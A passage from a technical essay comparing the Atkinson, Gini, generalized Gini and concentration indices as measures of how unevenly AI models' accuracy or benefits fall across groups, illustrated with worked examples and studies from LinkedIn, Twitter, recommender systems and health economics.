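An experiment can also reduce inequality among its participants while increasing it across the site. Suppose three members make 1, 8 and 10 visits, and a feature offered only to the last two raises the 8 to 9. At ε = 0.5, the index for the two participants falls from 0.003 to 0.001, but the index for all three members rises from 0.143 to 0.145. Saint-Jacques and colleagues therefore estimated a site-wide index as well, which is easy to compute because it depends only on the number of members and the sums of x and x^(1−ε).

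Each month a team selected the experiments with the largest effects in either direction and met the engineers responsible. One feature, which alerted job seekers within minutes of a suitable posting, raised engagement more among poorly connected members than well-connected ones. LinkedIn multiplied the published percentages by a random number for confidentiality, so their sizes mean little. Across thousands of experiments, the researchers found that changes with no effect on the average often affected inequality, usually unintentionally. Faster pages and a version of the app for slow connections reduced inequality by helping the least engaged members. Bundling notifications also reduced it, but mainly by affecting the most engaged. These lessons are qualitative, and the researchers didn't count how many experiments support each one.

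The paper interprets a rise of 0.01 in the index to mean that someone with the chosen ε would rather lose 1% of visits than release the feature. That is right only if the feature leaves the average unchanged. If the feature raises the average enough, the same person should want it released.

### Comparing models with different averages

Heidari and colleagues include the average benefit when they compare models. In their example, model A gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and model D gives them 0.78, 0.90, 0.92, 1.10 and 1.30. Every inequality index ranks A above D, although four people are much better off under D and the fifth loses only 0.02. This is an example of what philosophers call the levelling-down objection. The researchers propose judging models behind a "veil of ignorance", John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose between arrangements without knowing which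 position they will occupy.

Heidari and colleagues' welfare measure is the average of b^α over all the people affected, where b is a person's benefit and an α between 0 and 1 represents aversion to risk. The same average determines Atkinson's equivalent when ε = 1 − α. The equivalent already solves the problem in the example, because at ε = 1 it is 0.984 for D and 0.8 for A, and A scores higher only if ε exceeds about 65. Heidari and colleagues prove that the welfare measure and the Atkinson index rank two models identically when the models have the same mean benefit. An evaluator whose models differ in average accuracy should therefore compare the equivalents, and use the index to show what fraction of the average is lost to inequality.

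They also trained models to minimise prediction error while keeping welfare above a set minimum. The tests used records of 5,278 defendants from COMPAS and crime data from 1,994 communities. As the minimum rose, the Atkinson index fell on both data sets, as did the gap in false negative rates between racial groups, but the models became less accurate.

On the crime data, training met a high minimum mostly by adding a constant to every prediction. Heidari and colleagues prove that this is the best solution when the true values are an exact linear function of the inputs. Adding the same amount to every benefit lowers any relative index but leaves the gap between group averages unchanged. A lender can use this approach by being more generous to all applicants, but the developer of a speech recogniser cannot just add ten points of accuracy for every accent.

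### Who chooses epsilon

Critics can object that the index only turns the dispute into one about the value of ε. Income data support this objection, since the inequality ranking of the United States and India reverses at an ε of about 1.75. Model X, by contrast, is more unequal than model Y at every positive ε, but the size of the loss still varies with ε, from almost nothing to half of the average.

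LinkedIn's researchers proposed setting ε by questioning the decision-maker. Their questionnaire asks the respondent to imagine running a company that is on course for a million visits a week, with half the users accounting for 95% of them. Engineers can bring the split to 70/30, but the total will fall. The lowest total the respondent would accept determines ε. An answer of 900,000 implies an ε of about 0.22, and 750,000 implies about 0.5. An ε of 1 would mean accepting a total as low as 476,000. Few executives would accept so large a drop, so a value of 1, which looks moderate in the table above, is a strong commitment when the initial gap is this wide. The method also reflects only the preferences of the people who fill in the questionnaire, and the worst-served users are not among them.

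Another approach is to estimate ε from data on income and well-being. Schwartz and Winship report that crude estimates fell between one half and two thirds, but these may not carry over to accuracy. Семенов suggests a "natural" ε, the value at which the equivalent equals the median. This works for incomes, whose median is usually below the mean. For model Y it gives an ε just under 4. Model X has a median of 0.70 and a mean of 0.60, so no positive ε meets this condition. The same will happen whenever a model serves most groups well and a few badly.

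The best reply is that other indices involve a similar choice but leave it implicit. Schwartz and Winship found that, in Kuznets's data, the Gini ranked almost every pair of distributions the same way as an Atkinson index with ε between 0.55 and 0.95, while the coefficient of variation's rankings were closest to those of an Atkinson index with ε of 0.01. They recommend reporting the Atkinson index at several values of ε, from about 0.25 to 2.5. A reader who disagrees with the evaluator's priorities can then use the result for the ε that matches their own.

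### Zero scores

Benefits of zero are a harder problem. When ε is 1 or more, a single zero makes the equivalent zero and the index 1, its maximum, however well the model serves everyone else. If X's worst-served group scored 0 instead of 0.30, the index at ε = 1 would rise from 0.056 to 1. It would also be 1 if three of the four groups scored 0, so the index can't distinguish the two cases.

Several recent uses of the Atkinson index are in recommender systems, where zeros are common. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) adopts it to measure how unevenly a system's effectiveness is spread across users or groups. *Stairway to Fairness* (2025) includes it in a comparison of fairness measures for recommendations by four language models, among them Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On a set of film ratings, the models' hit rates were between 0.26 and 0.38, so most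 lists contained nothing the user wanted and scored zero. *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics* (Lazovich, Belli and colleagues, 2021) tests the index on the attention received by over 100 million Twitter authors, including those with no engagement. The paper's statement that the index approaches 1 as ε increases is true of data with zeros, but for model X the limit is 0.5.

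Keeping ε below 1 avoids the breakdown. LinkedIn's published simulations stop at 0.99, and Heidari and colleagues, who gave wrongly refused people a benefit of 0, used 0.2 to compare classifiers. But this means that nobody with a stronger aversion to inequality can use the index on data that contain zeros. Even below 1, the index may add no information beyond accuracy. If each person asks one question and a fraction p get a correct answer, the index is 1 − p^(ε/(1−ε)). At ε = 0.5 this is the error rate, which is 0.4 for both X and Y.

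Some evaluators replace zeros with a small positive number, but the index then depends on the number they choose. If X's worst-served group is set to 0.01, the index at ε = 1 is 0.54, and if it is set to 0.001, the index is 0.74. One could defend giving the index its maximum value when a group scores zero, because perhaps no gain to other groups can compensate a group for which a model never works. But a test score of zero is weak evidence that the model never works for a group, since a group with a true accuracy of 20% has an 11% chance of scoring zero on ten questions.

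### Whether accuracy is like income

In Atkinson's function, each further unit of benefit counts for less than the last. This is plausible for money, because people meet their most urgent needs first, but accuracy may work differently. A transcript with 40% of its words right is hardly more useful than one with 30%, whereas a rise from 95% to 99% may mean the user no longer has to check the transcript.

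Atkinson's defenders can answer that u expresses the priorities of a social planner who ranks distributions, not how much satisfaction a person gets. Aaberge and colleagues stress that Atkinson differs from Dalton in this respect. A planner may hold that improvements for the worst-served group should come first, whatever its members can do with an extra point of accuracy. But that is an ethical position and needs its own defence, because evidence about diminishing returns to income does not support it.

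An evaluator who wants the index to reflect usefulness can keep Atkinson's method and change the function u. If each added point of accuracy is worth more than the last, a simple choice is u(x) = x². Model Y's equivalent is then 0.627, higher than its mean of 0.60. The index is −0.046, which means that under this function Y's unequal accuracies are better than 60% for everyone.

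## The case for the Gini index

The Gini index has no welfare function to choose and no parameter to set, so an evaluator can use it without a settled view of how much a further point of accuracy is worth. The Italian statistician Corrado Gini published it in 1912. In *The Role of Data and Metrics in Measuring Inequality Worldwide*, Ceriani and Verme (2026) merged twelve databases into a collection of more than 122,000 Gini values for 222 countries.

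### Two definitions of the same number

The first definition is the average gap between all pairs of units, divided by twice the mean. Model X has six pairs of groups. Three pairs differ by 0.40 and the other three are equal, so the gaps add up to 1.20. Model Y's gaps add up to 1.50. The average includes each pair in both directions and each group paired with itself, which makes 16 comparisons. The average gap is therefore 2.40/16 = 0.15 for X and 3.00/16 = 0.1875 for Y. Dividing by twice the mean (1.20) gives a Gini index of 0.125 for X and 0.156 for Y.

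The second definition uses the Lorenz curve. The four strips under X's curve have a total area of 0.4375, compared with 0.5 for the triangle under the diagonal, so X's Gini is 1 − 2 × 0.4375 = 0.125. The area under Y's curve is 0.4219, so Y's Gini is 0.156.

To see why the two agree, sort the benefits from lowest to highest and call them x₍₁₎, …, x₍ₙ₎. The unit at rank i is the higher of the two in i − 1 pairs and the lower in n − i pairs. Its benefit is therefore added i − 1 times and subtracted n − i times in the total of the gaps, and

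G(x) = Σᵢ (2i − n − 1) x₍ᵢ₎ / (n²μ).

Adding up the strips under the Lorenz curve gives the same expression, because the benefit at rank i contributes to the height of the curve at rank i and every higher rank. With four groups, the coefficients are −3, −1, 1 and 3.

Published Gini formulas vary, so testing one on a simple list before using it is useful. The estimator in Vila and Saulo (2026), *Two Tunable Gini-Type Measures with U-Statistic Estimation*, leaves out each unit's comparison with itself. This suits a random sample from a large population, but it raises X's value to 0.167 and breaks the population principle.

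### Weights that depend on rank

The sorted formula shows how much a transfer counts. If a small amount δ moves from the unit at rank j to the unit at a lower rank i, and nobody's rank changes, the Gini falls by

2(j − i)δ / (n²μ).

The two units' scores do not appear in this expression. All that matters is how many places apart they are.

The Gini index weights a transfer between two groups by how many ranks apart they are. Suppose a speech recogniser has accuracies of 0.20, 0.40, 0.70, 0.75, 0.78, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 for eight dialects. Moving one percentage point from the dialect at 0.90 to the one at 0.70 lowers the Gini index five times as much as moving one from 0.40 to 0.20, because the first pair is five ranks apart and the second pair is one rank apart. If the other four dialects score 0.25, 0.28, 0.30 and 0.35 instead, the transfer from 0.40 to 0.20 lowers the index five times as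 much as the one from 0.90 to 0.70. The Theil index weights transfers by accuracy level, so the transfer from 0.40 to 0.20 lowers it 2.8 times as much as the other in both cases, whatever the remaining dialects score.

For a given gap in scores, the Gini is most sensitive to transfers where the units are most crowded. In income data, this is usually near the middle. When a model serves most groups well, most scores are near the top, so the Gini responds strongly to transfers between well-served groups and weakly to transfers between poorly served ones, a pattern few evaluators would choose deliberately.

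Someone who sees inequality as a matter of relative position may still prefer weights based on rank. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality of Medical Health Resource Allocation in China*, fault the Atkinson index because its welfare function ignores each person's rank.

### The defenders' case

Amartya Sen gave the pairwise definition a moral reading. In any pair, the person with less suffers from the comparison in proportion to the gap, and the Gini adds up these complaints. In model X, the worst-served group has a complaint of 0.40 against each of the other three groups, which have none. In model Y, each group at 0.45 has complaints totalling 0.60, and the group at 0.60 has a complaint of 0.30 against the best-served group. Y's total is 1.50 and X's is 1.20, so the Gini ranks Y as more unequal.

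On this reading, anyone who accepts the Gini must also accept that a complaint of 0.30 counts the same whether it comes from a group at 0.60 or a group at 0.10. They must also accept that a complaint counts even if no one makes the comparison. Speakers of one language, for example, rarely know how well a chatbot works in another.

The Gini is also informative when some groups score 0. If X's worst-served group scored 0 instead of 0.30, the Gini would rise from 0.125 to 0.25, and if three of the four groups scored 0, it would be 0.75. The Atkinson index with an inequality aversion of 1 would be at its maximum in both cases. The Gini is undefined only when every unit scores 0. However, with only one right-or-wrong question per person, the Gini equals the error rate, which is 0.4 for both X and Y.

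The Gini index has no parameter, so an evaluator cannot try several settings and report the most flattering one. But a reader who disagrees with its weights cannot change them either. The index's familiarity is less helpful than it seems, because Ceriani and Verme document that published Ginis differ according to the welfare metric, the reference unit and the survey design. If income Ginis are hard to compare with one another, comparing a Gini for accuracy with one of them is of little use.

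### Choosing the rank weights

Generalized Gini functions keep the idea of weighting by rank but let the evaluator choose the weights. They measure welfare, so higher values are better:

g(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ x₍ᵢ₎, with 1 = w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0.

The weight w₁ goes to the worst-served unit. Dividing the result by the sum of the weights gives a weighted average accuracy, which is easier to interpret.

| Weights, worst-served to best-served | Model X | Model Y | Better model |
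|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.300 | 0.450 | Y |
| 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.487 | 0.500 | Y |
| 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.540 | 0.525 | X |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.500 | 0.450 | X |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | equal |

The first row puts all the weight on the worst-served group, and the last is the ordinary average. The third row uses the Gini's evenly falling weights, so it ranks distributions with the same mean exactly as the Gini does. Weights that fall faster favour Y, because its worst-served group does better.

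Do and Usunier (2022), in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, used these functions to decide what a recommender system should show. Such a system affects two sides. Users want good recommendations, and the makers of songs or films want exposure, which depends on how often and how high up a list their items appear. The system maximises

(1 − λ) × (generalized Gini function of users' benefits) + λ × (generalized Gini function of items' exposure),

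where λ sets the balance between the two sides. The total exposure is fixed, because each list has the same number of places. For items, maximising the function with evenly falling weights is therefore the same as minimising the Gini. For users the total can change, and a system that minimised the Gini directly might make some of them worse off to no one's benefit. Maximising the welfare function with positive weights avoids this.

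Do and Usunier also give a theoretical reason for preferring rank weights to a sum of transformed benefits like Atkinson's. They call a set of rankings efficient if no other set raises one of the cumulative totals, counted up from the worst-served user or least-exposed item, without lowering another. Every efficient set maximises a generalized Gini objective for some choice of weights, but some efficient sets do not maximise any of the additive functions used in earlier work.

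The function is hard to optimise because it has a kink wherever two units swap ranks, and standard optimisation methods need smooth functions. Do and Usunier replaced it with a smooth approximation that they made more exact at each step. They tested the method on music data from about 2,000 Last.fm users and on film ratings covering 15,000 users and 15,000 films. It achieved better trade-offs than the alternatives between users' benefits and the Gini index of item exposure, and also did better when the goal was to help the worst-served quarter or half of users. They had expected this, because their method optimised the same quantities on which the test scored it. The test also treated users' estimated preferences as their true ones. A simpler version without smoothing stopped short of the best solution on the music data but reached it on the film data.

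Vila and Saulo also change how much each gap counts, regardless of rank, by replacing the gap with a function that gives small gaps proportionally less weight than large ones. They describe the opposite effect, but their function is convex in the gap. The resulting index approaches the ordinary Gini as a parameter p grows. It isn't scale invariant, so for any fixed p, it gives different results when accuracies are in percent than when they are fractions.

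### When groups overlap

The Gini index's main technical weakness appears when units belong to larger groups. Suppose a speech recogniser serves two languages with three dialects each, and an update changes its accuracy on individual dialects without changing the average for either language.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracies, language A | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.85 |
| Accuracies, language B | 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 | 0.62, 0.65, 0.68 |
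| Gini within A | 0.267 | 0.244 |
| Gini within B | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| **Gini of all six dialects** | **0.176** | **0.182** |
| Within-group term | 0.068 | 0.059 |
| Between-group term | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Overlap term | 0.043 | 0.058 |

Inequality falls within both languages, yet total inequality rises. In language A, the distance between the best and worst dialects shrinks from 0.60 to 0.55, and the Gini of three units with a fixed mean depends only on this distance. But the distance between A's middle and best dialects grows from 0.30 to 0.50, and all three of B's dialects lie between them. These two dialects are one rank apart within A but four ranks apart among all six dialects, so the widening between them counts for much more in the total Gini.

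*A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* explains that the Gini usually splits into a within-group term, a between-group term and an overlap term, which can override the within-group effect. The within-group term is the sum of the groups' own Ginis, each multiplied by the group's share of the population and its share of the benefit. The between-group term is the Gini calculated from the group averages, and the overlap term is the remainder. Lambert and Aronson (1993), in *Inequality Decomposition Analysis and the Gini Coefficient Revisited*, located this remainder on the Lorenz diagram. If the units are ordered by group, starting with the group with the lowest mean, and then by benefit within each group, the curve of their cumulative shares lies on or above the true Lorenz curve. The overlap term is twice the area between the two curves.

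An additively decomposable index cannot behave like this. The mean log deviation falls within both languages, and its total falls from 0.084 to 0.065.

The reversal needs two conditions. First, the groups' ranges must overlap. Model Y's accuracies are 0.45 and 0.45 in one language and 0.60 and 0.90 in the other, which do not overlap, so its Gini splits exactly into 0.125 between languages and 0.031 within them. Second, the change inside at least one group must narrow some gaps and widen others, so that the group's old and new Lorenz curves cross. In A, the worst-served dialect's share of total accuracy rises from 13% to 20%, but the combined share of the bottom two falls from 47% to 43%. If no group's curve fell at any point, and the groups' means stayed the same, the total Gini could not rise.

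An evaluator who compares a single list of groups can therefore ignore the problem. It matters when a company asks each team to reduce the Gini for its own language but judges the result by the Gini for all users, because every team could meet its target while the overall Gini rose.

Two recent papers remove the third term. Heikkuri and Schief (2026), in *Subgroup Decomposition of the Gini Coefficient*, derive from a set of axioms a unique pair of within-group and between-group terms that add up to the Gini. *Inequality decomposition analysis, the Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient* (2025) proposes a different decomposition. Neither changes the total Gini, so in the example at least one of the new terms has to rise even though each language's own Gini has fallen. Zagier, in *The Gini coefficient of composite populations*, classified the decomposable indices and judged all of them less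 attractive than the Gini in certain respects. He concluded that economists were justified in using the Gini anyway.

### Seven metrics tested on Twitter

Lazovich and colleagues, most of whom worked at Twitter, asked which inequality metric would be most useful to the company's engineers. They studied more than 100 million authors, covering everyone who had at least one follower and whose tweets the system had selected for display in August 2021. They counted how often readers saw, liked, shared or replied to each author's tweets. A tweet counted as seen if at least half of it was on screen for half a second.

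They compared the Gini and Atkinson indices with five simpler metrics. Two are ratios between the top and bottom of the distribution, one comparing the values at two percentiles and the other the shares held by two groups. The third is the share held by the top X%. The fourth is the fraction of authors at the bottom who together have as much as the top X%. The fifth is the point that divides authors into two groups, each with half of the total.

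| Metric | Population size | Adjustable | Scale | Subgroups | User focus | Interpretability | Stability | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | yes | no | yes | yes | no | low | high | medium |
| Atkinson | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | low | high | medium |
| Top X% share | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | high | high | high |
| Percentile ratio | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | medium | low | medium |
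| Share ratio | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | medium | low | medium |
| Equivalent to top X% | no | yes | yes | no | yes | medium | high | low |
| Equal-share point | no | no | yes | no | yes | high | high | low |

"Subgroups" means that the metric is easy to calculate from its values in subgroups, and "user focus" means that it translates into numbers of people. Stability is how little the metric changes when one resamples the authors, and effect size is how clearly it separates different distributions.

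The top X% share did best. Engineers can easily grasp "the top 1% of authors get 95% of all impressions", but a change of 0.02 in the Gini means little to most of them. Attention was also so concentrated that the Gini exceeded 0.95 for every type of engagement, which left little room for differences. The ratios did worst on stability. They were undefined for every type except views, because the bottom fifth of authors received none.

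The ranking depends heavily on the chosen criteria, which do not include the transfer principle. Moving attention from one author to another within the bottom 99% does not change the top 1% share. Percentile ratios can even move in the wrong direction. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* shows that a transfer from someone at the 5th percentile to someone at the 10th can lower the ratio of the 90th percentile to the 10th. Of the seven metrics, only the Gini and Atkinson indices always move in the right direction after a transfer.

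The Gini index also does not fully deserve its "yes" for subgroups. Lazovich and colleagues justify that rating by calling the total Gini a weighted average of the subgroups' Ginis, but the total also includes between-group and overlap terms.

The metrics helped identify where inequality came from. Tweets that the system recommended from accounts a reader did not follow were more unevenly spread across authors than tweets from accounts the reader did follow. The difference between the two Ginis was largest among authors with few followers and almost zero among those with very many. An outside study, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, also used the Gini and found that, among the accounts its participants followed, it was 0.72 for tweets published and 0.83 for tweets shown. Lazovich and colleagues recommend using such metrics alongside comparisons between demographic groups,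 which the metrics cannot replace.

### Class accuracy and the 0.4 threshold

*Discovering the Hidden Role of Gini Index in Prompt-Based Classification* (Lin, 2026) applies the index to language models that sort texts into categories. The units are the categories, and the benefit is the share of each category's texts that the model labels correctly. Llama-2-13b, sorting news articles, scored 0.85 for world news, 0.98 for sport, 0.97 for business and 0.19 for technology, giving a Gini index of 0.21. Llama-2-70b, sorting descriptions of drug interactions into five types, scored 0, 0.03, 0.04, 0.20 and 0.87, giving a Gini index of 0.67.

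Lin then minimised the Gini by adjusting the probabilities that the models gave to each category. For the news articles, accuracy rose to 0.85 on technology and fell from 0.97 to 0.85 on business, and the Gini dropped to 0.03. For the drug interactions, the Gini fell to 0.14 and average accuracy rose from 0.23 to 0.37, but the best category's accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.45. Little of the improvement was due to the Gini itself, since minimising the plain average gap between categories, without dividing by the mean, gave almost identical results for the news articles.

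Lin treats a Gini above 0.4 as a sign of strong imbalance. The threshold comes from the study of Chinese health care by Jin and colleagues, who took it from what they call general international standards for income. Under those standards, a Gini below 0.3 is "particularly equitable", 0.3 to 0.4 is normal, above 0.4 raises concern and above 0.6 is dangerous. The threshold varies even within health research, since *The impact of health resource enhancement* uses an alert value of 0.5. The Gini also depends heavily on what the resource is measured against. Jin and colleagues compare hospital beds across China's provinces and find a Gini of 0.07 by population and 0.639 by land area.

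The threshold fails for accuracy because accuracy cannot exceed 1. For any two scores x and y between 0 and 1, the gap |x − y| is at most x(1 − y) + y(1 − x). Averaged over all pairs, the right-hand side is 2μ(1 − μ), and dividing by 2μ gives

G ≤ 1 − μ.

A model with an average accuracy above 0.60 therefore cannot reach a Gini of 0.4, however unevenly it performs. The news classifier's average was 0.75, so its Gini could not have been much above 0.25. Its actual Gini of 0.21 was more than four-fifths of that maximum, but Lin treats it as low and describes the system as relatively balanced given its average performance. A model that is always right for nine of ten groups and always wrong for the other has a Gini of 0.10, well inside the "particularly equitable" range.

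## The case for the concentration index

The Gini, Theil and Atkinson indices all satisfy anonymity, so they measure how unequal the scores are but not which groups have the low ones. Suppose a speech recogniser has model X's accuracies, 0.30 for one dialect and 0.70 for three others. Its Gini index is 0.125 whether speakers of the first dialect are the country's poorest or its richest. Many people would object more if they were the poorest, because the low accuracy would add to an existing disadvantage. The concentration index, which health economists use to measure how strongly good health is associated with income, has opposite signs in the two cases.

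### Ranking units by advantage

The index requires two facts about each unit: its benefit and its social advantage, such as its members' income or the amount of text that exists in their language. A concentration curve orders the units from least to most advantaged and plots the cumulative share of the benefit against the cumulative share of units. The curve can rise above the diagonal if disadvantaged units have more than a proportionate share of the benefit, whereas a Lorenz curve never can because it orders units by the benefit itself.

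The concentration index is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve, counting area below the diagonal as positive and area above it as negative. *When the technical is also normative* (Contoyannis, Hurley and Walli-Attaei, 2022) describes the convention that a positive index means the benefit is concentrated among the better off ("pro-rich") and a negative index means it is concentrated among the worse off ("pro-poor"). If an evaluator enters error rates instead of accuracies, a positive index means that errors are concentrated among the better off.

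As a formula,

C(x) = (2/μ) · Cov(x, R),

where Cov is the covariance and Rᵢ is the fractional rank of unit i, the share of the population that is less advantaged plus half of the unit's own share. Four groups of equal size have ranks of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. For units of equal size, the formula becomes

C(x) = Σᵢ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n²μ).

This is the sorted formula for the Gini, except that i is now the unit's position by advantage. The two indices are therefore equal when ranking units by advantage gives the same order as ranking them by how well they are served. When the order is reversed, the concentration index is minus the Gini, and for any other order it lies between these two values.

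| Scores, least to most advantaged group | Concentration index | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Model X: 0.30, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Model X: 0.70, 0.30, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.042 | 0.125 |
| Model X: 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.30 | −0.125 | 0.125 |
| Model Y: 0.45, 0.45, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| Model Y: 0.60, 0.45, 0.90, 0.45 | 0 | 0.156 |

In the last row, the weighted sum is −3 × 0.60 − 0.45 + 0.90 + 3 × 0.45, which is exactly zero.

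### More weight for the least advantaged

Talih (2015), in *Examining Socioeconomic Health Disparities Using a Rank-Dependent Rényi Index*, points out that the concentration index looks neutral but is "value laden", because it gives more weight to groups of lower rank. A group with a rank of 0.2 counts four times as much as a group of the same size with a rank of 0.8. In 2002, the economist Adam Wagstaff made this weighting adjustable with a parameter v, which represents aversion to inequality between the advantaged and the disadvantaged. For units of equal size, the extended concentration index is

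C_v(x) = 1 − Σᵢ (1 − Rᵢ)^(v−1) xᵢ / (μ Σᵢ (1 − Rᵢ)^(v−1)).

The standard index has v = 2. At v = 3, the group with a rank of 0.2 counts 16 times as much as the one at 0.8. (Talih's printed formula has an extra factor of v, which would make the index −1 instead of 0 for equal scores at v = 2.)

| Scores, least to most advantaged group | v = 2 | v = 3 | v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X: 0.30, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.125 | 0.222 | 0.294 |
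| Model X: 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.30 | −0.125 | −0.159 | −0.165 |
| Model Y: 0.60, 0.45, 0.90, 0.45 | 0 | 0.024 | 0.036 |

As v grows without limit, only the least advantaged group's distance from the mean matters. For model X, the index approaches 0.5 if that group's accuracy is 0.30 and −0.167 if it is 0.70. Model Y's index eventually falls back to zero because its least advantaged group has exactly the average accuracy. Contoyannis and colleagues warn against comparing values calculated with different parameters.

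Wagstaff also combined the index with the average in μ(1 − C_v), which health economists call the achievement index. It is an average that gives more weight to less advantaged groups. At v = 2, model X's achievement is 0.525 if the 0.30 belongs to the least advantaged group and 0.675 if it belongs to the most advantaged.

### Splitting the index into factors

An evaluator can also ask which factors account for the tilt towards the advantaged. Suppose a regression expresses each unit's benefit as a sum of factors z₁, …, z_K, each multiplied by a coefficient β_k, plus a constant and an error e. Since covariances add up,

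C(x) = Σ_k (β_k z̄_k / μ) · C(z_k) + (2/μ) · Cov(e, R),

where z̄_k is the factor's mean. The expression in the first brackets is an elasticity, the percentage by which the benefit changes when the factor changes by 1%. Each factor's contribution is its elasticity times its own concentration index, and the last term is the part the factors don't explain. *Decomposition of socioeconomic inequalities in glaucoma knowledge in Taiwan* applies this method to what people know about an eye disease.

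Suppose model X's least advantaged group speaks the only one of the four dialects without a large collection of training recordings. Having a collection is associated with accuracy 0.40 higher, three-quarters of the dialects have one, and mean accuracy is 0.60, so the elasticity of accuracy with respect to having a collection is 0.40 × 0.75 / 0.60 = 0.5. The concentration index for having a collection is 0.25. Multiplying this by the elasticity gives 0.125, which is all of model X's concentration index for accuracy.

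In *Digital Divide*, Jasiak, MacKenzie and Tuvaandorj (2026) used a survey of 17,409 Canadians to study who takes part in digital life. Online banking was concentrated among people with higher incomes, but employment and education together accounted for nearly half of that concentration.

Such a split does not predict what would happen if someone changed a factor. *Causal inference targeting a concentration index for studies of health inequalities* (2024) treats the effect of more education on the index as a separate, causal question and develops estimators for it. In the dialect example, new recordings might not help if the real problem is speakers' cheap microphones.

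### How health researchers used the index

Contoyannis and colleagues reviewed 44 health inequality studies, published between 2015 and 2017, that used the concentration index or one of its variants. In 38 of them, the researchers reported only whether inequality was pro-rich or pro-poor and did not interpret its size. Some described their results as "modest" or "large" without giving a criterion.

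Variants of the index also caused confusion. In 21 studies, researchers used the Wagstaff index, the Erreygers index or both, which are versions for outcomes with an upper limit. Several called these versions corrections, or simply "the concentration index", and several compared their values with those of the standard index, although the three indices are based on different ideas of inequality. In 14 studies, researchers compared places or periods using outcomes with an upper limit but did not state the index's possible range.

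Three research teams used a rule of thumb to try to interpret the size of the index. Multiplying the standard index by 75 gives roughly the percentage of all health that would have to move from the richer half of the population to the poorer half to bring the index to zero. All three teams applied the rule to a variant of the index, for which it isn't valid unless reformulated.

Even with the standard index, the result of such a transfer is easy to mistake for equality. For model X with the 0.30 in the least advantaged group, the rule gives a transfer of 9.4%. If each group gives or receives in proportion to its distance from the middle of the ranking, the exact figure is 10%, and the scores become 0.48, 0.76, 0.64 and 0.52. The concentration index is then zero, but the Gini is still 0.10. Walsh and Cullinan, whom the review quotes, wrote that redistributing about 16.8% of childhood obesity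 in this way "would result in perfect equality", but it would remove only the overall tendency for obesity to vary with income.

### AI evaluations with and without it

AI evaluators seem to have rarely used the concentration index to measure inequality in model performance. *Fairboard* (2026), a framework for assessing medical models, borrows seven inequality measures from health economics but not this one.

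The most similar existing study is about who uses AI. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) ranked occupations by wage in each country and measured how the value of the time saved by the chatbot Claude was spread across them. The index was 0.49 in the United States and 0.98 in Tanzania. The difference partly reflects the share of workers in professional occupations, which is below 5% in Tanzania. If all the gains went to the best-paid fraction p of workers, the index would be 1 − p, so it can come close to 1 only where a very small group of the best-paid workers receives almost all the gains.

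Several evaluators have the data to compute a concentration index of performance but analyse inequality and advantage separately. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) uses the Gini, the coefficient of variation and two gap measures to compare how accurately language models simulate the values of people in different countries, then separately relates accuracy to national income. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), the models' errors were smaller for richer countries, and national income explained 11% to 27% of the variation in error, depending on the model.

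The concentration index joins the two steps. One can rewrite its formula as

C(x) = 2 · r · CV · σ_R,

where r is the correlation between benefit and advantage rank, CV is the coefficient of variation and σ_R is the standard deviation of the ranks, about 0.29 when there are many units of equal size. A high correlation can occur with trivial differences. If four groups score 0.600, 0.601, 0.602 and 0.603 in order of advantage, the correlation is 1 but the concentration index is only 0.001. For languages the tilt is much larger. The average scores that Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, report for five tiers of language resources rise from 0.421 to 0.696, which gives an index of 0.10 if each tier counts equally.

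Research on image models compares income groups directly. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023) found that CLIP represented photographs from poorer households less accurately. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) narrowed SigLIP 2's performance gap between high and low incomes by 11% when it described objects by function instead of name. For example, it described a dishwasher as an object that cleans dishes and utensils. A concentration index would also show whether performance became more even across the whole income range.

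### Who counts as advantaged

The index's usefulness depends on how the groups are ranked. Speakers of a language may be rich even though little text exists in it, so ranking languages by income can give a different result from ranking them by text. If the two most advantaged groups in the last row of the first table swap ranks, model Y's index rises from 0 to 0.094. Researchers often have more than one plausible measure to rank by. *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, which tests models that predict dementia, measures social status both by the deprivation of the patient's neighbourhood and by features of the patient's home. Jasiak and colleagues rank the same Canadians by income and by digital literacy.

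Small disagreements about the ranking matter less when there are many groups. Swapping two neighbouring groups of equal size changes the index by 2/(n²μ) times the difference between their scores. In the example with four groups, the change is 0.094. With 50 languages and the same two scores and mean, it would be 0.0006. For larger disagreements, an evaluator can calculate the index under each ranking and check whether its sign stays the same. But no ranking shows how far apart the groups are. The language with the least text has the same rank whether it has slightly less than the next one or almost none.

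Categories such as gender and religion have no natural order, so Google's HEAL framework orders groups by their health. Schaekermann and Horn (2024) explain in *HEAL* that the aim is for a medical model to work better for groups whose health is worse, which corresponds to a negative concentration index rather than zero. Spitz, Chelliah and colleagues (2024), in *Health equity assessment of machine learning performance (HEAL)*, define the metric as the probability, estimated by repeated resampling, that performance and health have a negative rank correlation.

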